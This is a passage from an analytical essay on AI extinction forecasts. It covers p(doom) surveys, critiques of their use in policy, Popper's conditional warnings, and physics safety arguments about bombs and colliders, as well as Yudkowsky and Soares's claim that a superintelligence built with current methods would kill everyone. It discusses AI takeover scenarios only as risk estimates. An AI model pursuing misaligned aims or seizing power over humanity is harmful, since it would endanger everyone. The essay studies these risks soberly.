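| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter gave 1% or more |
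| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | By 2050, 1% and 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% | Mean 50.5% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 (Kauk) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

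The Harvard figure mostly illustrates sampling bias, since people who attend an event on AI risk are not typical even of people who know about AI. The researcher survey may also have been skewed by who chose to respond. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace argues that critics underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

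The wording matters even within one sample. Grace and colleagues asked a second random group about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The general question includes this outcome among others, so this outcome alone cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet 51% of that group gave it more than a 10% chance, against 47% for the general question. That gap could be due to chance, but the survey's questions about timing produced a much larger one. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could beat humans at every task by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation consists mostly of tasks.

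Milder outcomes are given higher probabilities. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The figures came from a Delphi study, the method that Beard and colleagues had recommended for AI. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers chose five years partly so that the experts would not have to speculate about a distant future. A short window also makes the answers easier to check. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.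 The risks surely overlap, so the implied figure is lower, though still alarming.

The AI models agreed with each other much more than the researchers did, but this is poor evidence that 10% is right. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Human forecasters who have read the same surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree.

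### The case against using the numbers

Advocates use these figures to argue for drastic action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the researcher survey and the personal estimates of famous scientists in proposing a worldwide halt. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to this use of the figures, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

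They begin with the principle that a state owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, so a forecaster whose number guides a restriction must be able to explain that number. The explanation can come from past cases, a theory or the forecaster's own judgment. They think past cases can't justify a forecast about AI because nothing that has happened is similar enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroid forecasters have a theory as well as a record, since physics connects the thousands of known small impacts to the rare large ones, but AI forecasters have no equivalent.

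That leaves only judgment as a basis for the probability, and on this point the tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters, and months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

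A good track record might still justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain a number. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at forecasting elections may not extend to extinction, and that exaggerating tiny risks barely affects a forecaster's accuracy score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

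That figure is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, in which case luck swamps the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 80,000 questions are enough. Even fewer are needed if all the events are rare. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those figures are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. A track record can therefore expose a habit of exaggerating small risks. But nobody can show that skill at those questions extends to AI, so the more important objection, about unfamiliar events, still stands.

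Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. Both explanations are plausible, though neither shows how large the bias is. Their claim that scoring rules push unsure forecasters toward the top of their range is less convincing. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5% is right to report an overall probability of about 2.5%.

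Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But they largely accept that a person can give a probability to a unique event, and object that the probabilities given for extinction from AI lack support. A reader's comment beneath their essay is more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the commenter asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the commenter thinks policies should also work if the danger is high.

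Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they do not discuss possible underestimates. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it is a judgment about who should bear the risk of error and is not evidence about the size of the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that even subjective estimates should help set priorities when knowledgeable people find the risk substantial.

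How precise a risk estimate a government needs depends on the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $100 trillion. A safety rule that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. A halt that costs $10 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth having only if the risk is above 20%. The median estimates of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, but the rule is worth having at both and the halt at neither. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even the superforecasters' estimate may be far too high. The rule would not be worth its cost if the risk were below 0.1%, but a critic who says the risk is that low is also relying on an estimate.

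They do see a role for forecasts of nearer events, which people can score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A good score on that question would be a reason to trust someone's views on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on whether the resulting systems would kill anyone.

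### Measurement, belief or figure of speech

Two instruments that measure the same thing should roughly agree, as NASA's and the European Space Agency's estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 did. Estimates of AI extinction differ far more, even among people who have spent months on the question, and they don't converge when the forecasters discuss them. The surveys measure the opinions of the people who answered, so a median of 5% is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. Treating that figure as a measurement of the danger itself, and calculating with it as engineers would with a failure rate, assumes more precision than it has.

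If p(doom) is a statement of belief, it has to be consistent with the speaker's other beliefs. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by superintelligence this century can't consistently give a 5% chance that anyone will build superintelligence in that time. The speaker should also be able to give reasons for the number, and should act on it or bet on it where a bet is possible. Listeners can reasonably disagree until they hear an argument that persuades them. The number is still useful to them because it shows what the speaker means by words like "serious risk". It can also reflect the speaker's doubts about their own argument.

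Sometimes p(doom) is closer to a figure of speech than to an estimate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the term wry. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave her p(doom) as 15% and called herself a techno-optimist, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Pinker's phrase "moods with decimal points" describes such numbers fairly, and it makes little sense to average them or multiply them by the value of human civilization.

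A stated probability of doom can be a considered belief or just a mood, and asking what it refers to is the way to find out which. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists personal estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. Someone with a considered belief should give a lower number for extinction alone than for extinction or disempowerment, and a lower one for doom by 2050 than by 2100. Someone who answers 20% every time is mainly expressing how worried they are.

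## Conditional warnings and unconditional predictions

Karl Popper contrasted science with prophecy in a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". Scientists mostly make conditional predictions, such as "If X takes place, then Y will take place". Prophets leave out the condition and announce that Y will take place. An engineer who says that a dam will burst if the water rises another three meters is making a conditional prediction, and people who hear it know what they have to prevent.

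Popper's main target was Marxism. He used the word historicism for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, and he thought historicists had misunderstood astronomy. Astronomers make unconditional predictions, such as the date of the eclipse of 2186. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought they could do this only by combining conditional laws with a statement that the right conditions hold. The laws describe how bodies move under gravity, and the statement describes where the Sun, Earth and Moon are now. This works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Empty space separates the solar system from other stars, and the planets keep repeating their orbits. Human societies keep changing in ways that don't repeat, so Popper saw no reason to expect that we could predict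 revolutions just because we can predict eclipses.

Even a forecast that an asteroid will hit Earth is now conditional on nobody deflecting it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds wherever its conditions do, but a trend can stop or reverse when its causes change. The steady improvement of AI models is a trend because it depends on investment, chips and new ideas. Anyone who extends it into the future assumes that the supply of these will continue.

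Popper's most ambitious argument was that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* answers that he defined future knowledge as what nobody knows yet, which doesn't show that every important forecast depends on it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build it. The argument also rules out much less than Popper wanted, since people who can't predict all of history might still correctly predict one thing, such as the fall of capitalism.

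Marx himself may not have been a prophet by Popper's definition, though he could sound like one. In the preface to *Capital* he wrote of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results". But the *Communist Manifesto* allows that a class struggle may end in the "common ruin" of both sides instead of a revolution, and Marx listed several forces that could offset the falling rate of profit he expected under capitalism. In 1881 he told the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich that the historical inevitability in his account of how capitalism arose applied only to Western Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws and did not hold many of the views Popper attributed to historicists.

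A sympathetic reader can restate Marx's forecast as a claim about what will happen if certain pressures continue and nothing offsets them. But the same reader can restate almost any prophecy this way by adding "unless something changes." Such a condition is informative only if the forecaster says beforehand what would change the outcome.

### Conditional prophecy in the Bible

Biblical prophets gave conditional warnings. In Jeremiah 18, the prophet watches a potter rework a spoiled pot, and God tells him that nations are like clay in his hands. God says he will relent if the people of a kingdom he has threatened to destroy give up their evil ways, and will withdraw a promise to build up a kingdom if its people turn to evil. This general rule makes a prophecy about a nation conditional even when the prophet mentions no condition.

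Jonah's prophecy had a date but no conditions. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. The king ordered everyone, even the animals, to fast and wear sackcloth, and God spared the city. Jonah was furious, and said he had tried to run away from the mission because he knew God would relent. He had some reason to care about his reputation, since Deuteronomy 18 says that if a prophet's prediction doesn't come true, God didn't send the message. Jonah's prediction failed this test even though God had sent it.

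Jeremiah benefited from the more forgiving rule. When priests wanted to execute him for prophesying the ruin of the Temple, some elders cited an earlier unfulfilled prophecy, which they treated as a success. The prophet Micah had said Jerusalem would become a heap of ruins, but King Hezekiah listened, God relented, and nobody killed Micah.

Popper's marker therefore has exceptions, since astronomy makes some unconditional predictions and scripture contains some conditional ones. It is more useful to ask how the condition is connected to the outcome. Anyone can study why water pressure breaks a dam, but Jeremiah's listeners had only his word that repentance would save Jerusalem.

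### Warnings that prevent the disaster

The accuracy of conditional warnings is hard to judge, because a warning that people heed can look just like one that was wrong. The best-documented case is the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation.

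The industry disputed the theory for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by roughly a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, tightened it several times and eventually ended nearly all production of CFCs. Scientists working for the United Nations concluded in 2022 that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

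Molina and Rowland's warning should be judged by what would have happened without the ban. Someone who knew only that the two chemists had predicted a disaster, and that it had not happened, could easily mistake them for failed doomsayers. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modeled an atmosphere in which production of these gases kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, by which time the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes.

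Nobody can observe a world without the ban, so these figures depend on the model. But scientists could check the chain of causes behind ozone loss in the real world. In 1987 they flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Atmospheric chlorine began to decline after the ban. A sect can also say that its prayers saved the world, but it has no such measurements to support the claim.

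When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how strongly that counts against the warning depends on whether people acted on it. Suppose, for illustration, that if a warning is sound, the chance of disaster is 90% if people ignore it and 5% if they act, and that if it is unsound, there will be no disaster either way. If people ignore the warning and no disaster follows, that outcome was ten times as likely if the warning was unsound (100%) as if it was sound (10%). If they act and no disaster follows, the probabilities are 100% and 95%, so the outcome is almost no evidence against the warning.

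Rowland once asked what use there was in a science that could make predictions if people only stood around waiting for them to come true. The German philosopher Hans Jonas similarly argued that prophets of doom make their prophecies to stop them from coming true. In a passage quoted in Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Jonas calls it the height of injustice to mock people who raised an alarm when the worst does not happen, because their warning may have helped prevent it.

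### Dupuy's proposal to treat catastrophe as fated

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher at Stanford, thinks ordinary conditional warnings are too weak to have this effect, because people can know that a catastrophe is coming without believing it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls how the writer Primo Levi tried to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist. If a disaster is only one of many possible futures, people tend to assume they will get a different one.

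Dupuy therefore proposes describing the catastrophe as fated, in the hope that people will then take it seriously enough to prevent it. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of his work, quotes him as calling catastrophes "ineluctable" and wanting people to predict them "so that they will not come true". He illustrates the idea with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, goes out dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

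The proposal looks contradictory, because a disaster that people can avert was never fated. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) describes it as talking of the apocalypse as if it were inevitable, in the hope of putting it off indefinitely. Dupuy tries to resolve the contradiction by distinguishing two ways of thinking about time. People usually picture the future as a tree and choose among its branches. In what he calls projected time, they treat the future as already fixed and let their expectation of it guide what they do now. This works well for an economic plan that people carry out because everyone expects it, but badly for a disaster, because if people prevent the disaster they expect, the expected future never arrives.

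Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it and a 10% chance if everyone is certain of it, with the chance falling steadily as people's expectation rises. If the public believes a forecast of *p*, the real chance is 0.8 − 0.7*p*, so only a forecast of about 47% stays accurate once people believe it. Forecasting certain disaster would cut the real chance to 10%, which would do far more good than the 47% forecast but be far less accurate. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that at least one accurate public forecast exists in cases like this, as long as people's reactions have no sudden jumps.

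Dupuy wants a prophecy that is useful without being false, so he makes the fated future slightly indeterminate, containing both the catastrophe and its avoidance. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he begins by separating indeterminacy, which belongs to the world, from uncertainty, which is a gap in people's knowledge. It is hard to see how this distinction would help someone decide whether to build a sea wall.

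Another objection is practical: people who are certain of doom may give up, which would raise the chance of disaster again. The invented example assumes that more fear always leads to more prevention. The method also works less well once the audience knows why the speaker is so sure. Dupuy himself has criticized the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial civilization to collapse, for calling the collapse certain, though he considers their role as prophets of doom essential in the present state of the world.

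### The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a conditional warning. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and the current understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating for effect. They also write that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. They want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to a superintelligence.

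Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, sums up the position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He finds two further claims in the book: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that governments should take dramatic action to stop this until better methods exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the title thesis an easy call, but they do not think it easy to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence soon.

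If superintelligence is the only way AI could cause a catastrophe, the overall probability has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

Suppose two people accept the thesis and think that superintelligence, if built, has a 95% chance of causing catastrophe. One thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build it, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 85.5%. The other expects a treaty to succeed and puts the chance of building it at 10%, which makes the overall probability 9.5%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of nine, although they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

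People can also agree that superintelligence is likely to be built but disagree about how dangerous it would be. Harms was answering a review of the book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligence. He multiplies this by the chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe (30%), that more sophisticated methods also fail (30%), that people don't shut it down after a near miss (40%) and that it is able to defeat humanity (80%), which gives 2.6%. Dividing by the 90% leaves a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if someone builds it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe nearly certain in that case.

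Harms objects that splitting a disaster into stages makes it look unlikely, because people tend to choose a moderate probability for each stage and may overlook other routes to it. The same technique can also make a disaster look likely. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, without knowing much about any of them, implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier stages into account, but it doesn't correct poor estimates.

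The words "anything remotely like current techniques" also limit the warning to certain methods. In the comments on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, an online post about his objections to the term, one reader argued that developers will use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the risk under present techniques could be far higher than the actual risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds it with methods like today's, a 30% chance that someone builds it with much better ones, and a 10% chance that nobody builds it. If the risk is 95% in the first case and 20% in the second, the total risk is 57% plus 6%, or 63%. Applying the 95% figure to both cases would give 85.5%.

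Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they can be confident about the outcome without knowing the details by comparing it to other easy predictions. Quirk quotes two of these in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*: a lottery player will almost certainly lose, whatever numbers they pick, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace its every molecule. These examples show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, but the lottery has known odds and the ice cube obeys well-tested laws of heat. Confidence about superintelligence has to come from a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, so it can be no stronger than the evidence for that theory.

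### When a condition is idle

"If the Sun rises tomorrow, the world will end" is a conditional sentence, but it amounts to a prophecy because nobody expects the condition to fail. Popper explains in his account of eclipses that a conditional prediction, combined with an assurance that its condition will hold, gives an unconditional one.

Yudkowsky has sometimes come close to giving that assurance. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post from April 1, 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable". Yudkowsky also told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Neither statement has a condition. On the simple equation, two probabilities can multiply to 99.5% only if each is at least 99.5%, so Yudkowsky would have to be almost certain that someone will build superintelligence.

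The book is more hopeful about prevention, but Kraus also quotes its forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". The reasons given are that companies are trying to build it, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that researchers will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. This ignores their argument for a treaty, though the forecast makes the misreading easier to understand. The forecast is compatible with hope for prevention if it describes what will happen unless governments intervene.

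Yudkowsky has also proposed a good way to tell whether a condition is real, which is to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. He prefers this question to p(doom), which he dislikes partly because he thinks people should discuss "action-conditional doom", the danger given a particular course of action. Readers of the post about his objections complained that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means or how much remaining risk would count as prevention. Even a rough answer is useful, because it identifies something people could do to make the condition fail. Someone who answers that no policy would work is making an unconditional prediction, even if they phrase it as a conditional.

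The size of the effect matters too. If the second factor is 95%, a treaty that cuts the chance of building from 90% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 76 percentage points, while one that cuts it from 99% to 98% lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one point. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a project of the University of Texas, were less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can stop the building. A reader who accepts the book's thesis and shares the reviewers' pessimism will take the thesis as close to a prophecy, while a diplomat working on the treaty will take it as a practical warning.

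### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Many people who don't expect doom also remove the condition by calling superintelligence inevitable. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that almost anything is inevitable over a long enough period, including human extinction, so the claim needs a time limit. He doubts that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years, because by his count only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would have been much easier to call inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them. He adds that societies have largely given up nuclear power over safety concerns, though it is valuable. Like Popper, he contrasts human action with the movements of the planets.

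The argument from cost is the weakest of these, because costs can fall. A reader of the post on p(doom) argued that China and the United States might be able to enforce a permanent halt if human-level AI requires far larger models than today's, but that perhaps no policy would be enough if someone could adapt existing models for less than $50 million. Borretti's case is strongest for the next several years, while the companies remain few and easy to find.

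Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), Jordan noted that a social prediction is a social fact, so something may happen because people act as if it were bound to happen. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it is the opposite of the ozone warning. Borretti sees an example in the reasoning of AI executives who think superintelligence is coming anyway, so they had better build it first. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* reports a similar complaint from James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, that people who accept inevitability stop asking whether anyone should build the technology. In *AI is not inevitable*, the founder of the nonprofit Evitable explains why he is betting that society will reject AI.

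Yudkowsky and Soares's warning would remain conditional even if someone were certain to build superintelligence eventually. If an imperfect treaty left a 5% chance each year of someone building it, the chance of that happening would be 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty. Harms says MIRI's greatest hope is for a ban to slow progress enough for safety research to catch up. A superintelligence built decades from now with a much better understanding of AI would not meet the condition in the book's thesis.

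## Whether the cause of the catastrophe can be tested

A conditional warning relies on a theory of why the condition would lead to disaster. If the predicted disaster is extinction, people can often test the steps that would lead to it, though nobody can test the theory by waiting for the outcome. Physicists have tested such steps for the atomic bomb, which some of them feared would set fire to the air, and for particle colliders, which some members of the public feared would destroy the Earth.

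### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until more nitrogen fused, and so on around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and Teller and two colleagues wrote out the argument in a secret report in 1946.

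Teller and his colleagues compared how fast fusion would add energy to a patch of hot air with how fast the patch would lose it. Burning can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. This loss was understood well enough to calculate, but the gain depended on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. In their more pessimistic calculation, Teller and his colleagues assumed that the nuclei fuse whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. According to the report's abstract, reprinted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with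 a Nuclear Weapon*, a far larger bomb would lose even more energy as hot electrons passed it on to light.

In the early 1950s, as hydrogen bombs made it more pressing to know whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Its scientists, who were not told why the data mattered, found that the nuclei fuse less often than the report had assumed. The bomb makers had gone ahead without this crucial measurement, but their written argument used an assumed rate that overstated the danger. The experiment could have shown that the true rate was higher than the one they assumed.

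The physicists had good evidence about the mechanism, but their argument still had a gap, and they had no meaningful estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the report left a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and that it called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the report that could produce such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up, and that it was far too high.

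### Checking colliders against cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which might convert the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for this. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to survive, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, because positive lumps would repel other nuclei. The physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt each condition.

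Jaffe and colleagues could also check their conclusion against nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The team calculated that these rays had caused about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, compared with the 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> gold collisions that RHIC would produce in ten years.

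The comparison is imperfect, however, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it made would fly onward at great speed and probably break up, while two collider beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz found that the Moon's survival shows only that the risk from five years of RHIC is below about one in a thousand. They got a much lower limit from cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions could be slow enough to end up inside new stars, where they would cause explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which implies a risk below two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten-year life.

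Jaffe and colleagues found a loophole in this too. A strangelet that decayed fairly quickly might never reach a star but could still last long enough in a laboratory to cause a catastrophe. They considered this far-fetched and relied on theory to rule it out, remarking that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". That left the possibility that several well-supported theories were all wrong in the specific ways needed for a disaster.

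Jaffe and colleagues had been less careful in their first draft, which described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that even the limit of two in 100 million, multiplied by six billion people, allowed for an average of 120 deaths. He also pointed out that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, because the Moon's survival shows that the risk is below some value but not how far below. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassurance and relied more on their theoretical argument, but Kent found no sign that Brookhaven had asked for the experiment to be reauthorized on that basis.

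Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, recounts that an early safety study relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once, and that a later one used cosmic rays as evidence. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) pointed out that some cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than any collision in the LHC.

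Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made the fullest argument, in which each step matters only if the previous one fails. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep any electric charge they have, so the Earth would already have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays, without being harmed. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

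### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Mangano once spoke of a chance of disaster below 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a long physics argument contains a mistake is far greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such mistakes into account. If X is the catastrophe, then

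P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives only P(X | sound), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the risk. The total is about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the reported figure.

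Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both numbers in their example, which gives about one in a million. They then consider that their method may be mistaken. If there were a 10% chance that they were right to raise the figure to one in a million, and a 90% chance that the report's one in a billion should be kept, the average would again be about one in ten million.

Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a model of retractions in biomedicine, that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if readers examined every paper as closely as those in the best journals. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. In 1954, weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to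 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the RHIC argument also had a flaw. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this selection effect and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

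The weakest number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano protested at a conference that he could apply a one-in-1,000 chance "to everything". Ord replied that the method was only for experiments that might end humanity. Ord and colleagues' paper gives a better answer: nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has a mechanism by which it would, and holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal. A flaw in a safety argument matters when someone has already described a plausible way for the disaster to happen.

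The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone is 70% sure that an argument for AI doom is sound, and puts the chance of extinction at 99% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 69.3% plus 1.5%, or about 71%.

Very confident optimists also have to allow for mistakes in their reasoning. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay put the chance that one AI or one person will become more powerful than everyone else combined within ten years at less than 0.001%, and called this a guess. If there is a 1% chance that the commenter's reasoning is badly wrong, and a 5% chance of this outcome if it is, the overall chance is at least 0.05%, or 50 times the 0.001% figure.

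### The case that AI doom is untestable

In these physics disputes, most of the steps relied on theories that scientists had been testing for decades. The founders of Mechanize think the case for AI doom has no such support. In their November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues examine the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that current training methods would give a superintelligence aims very different from human ones, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

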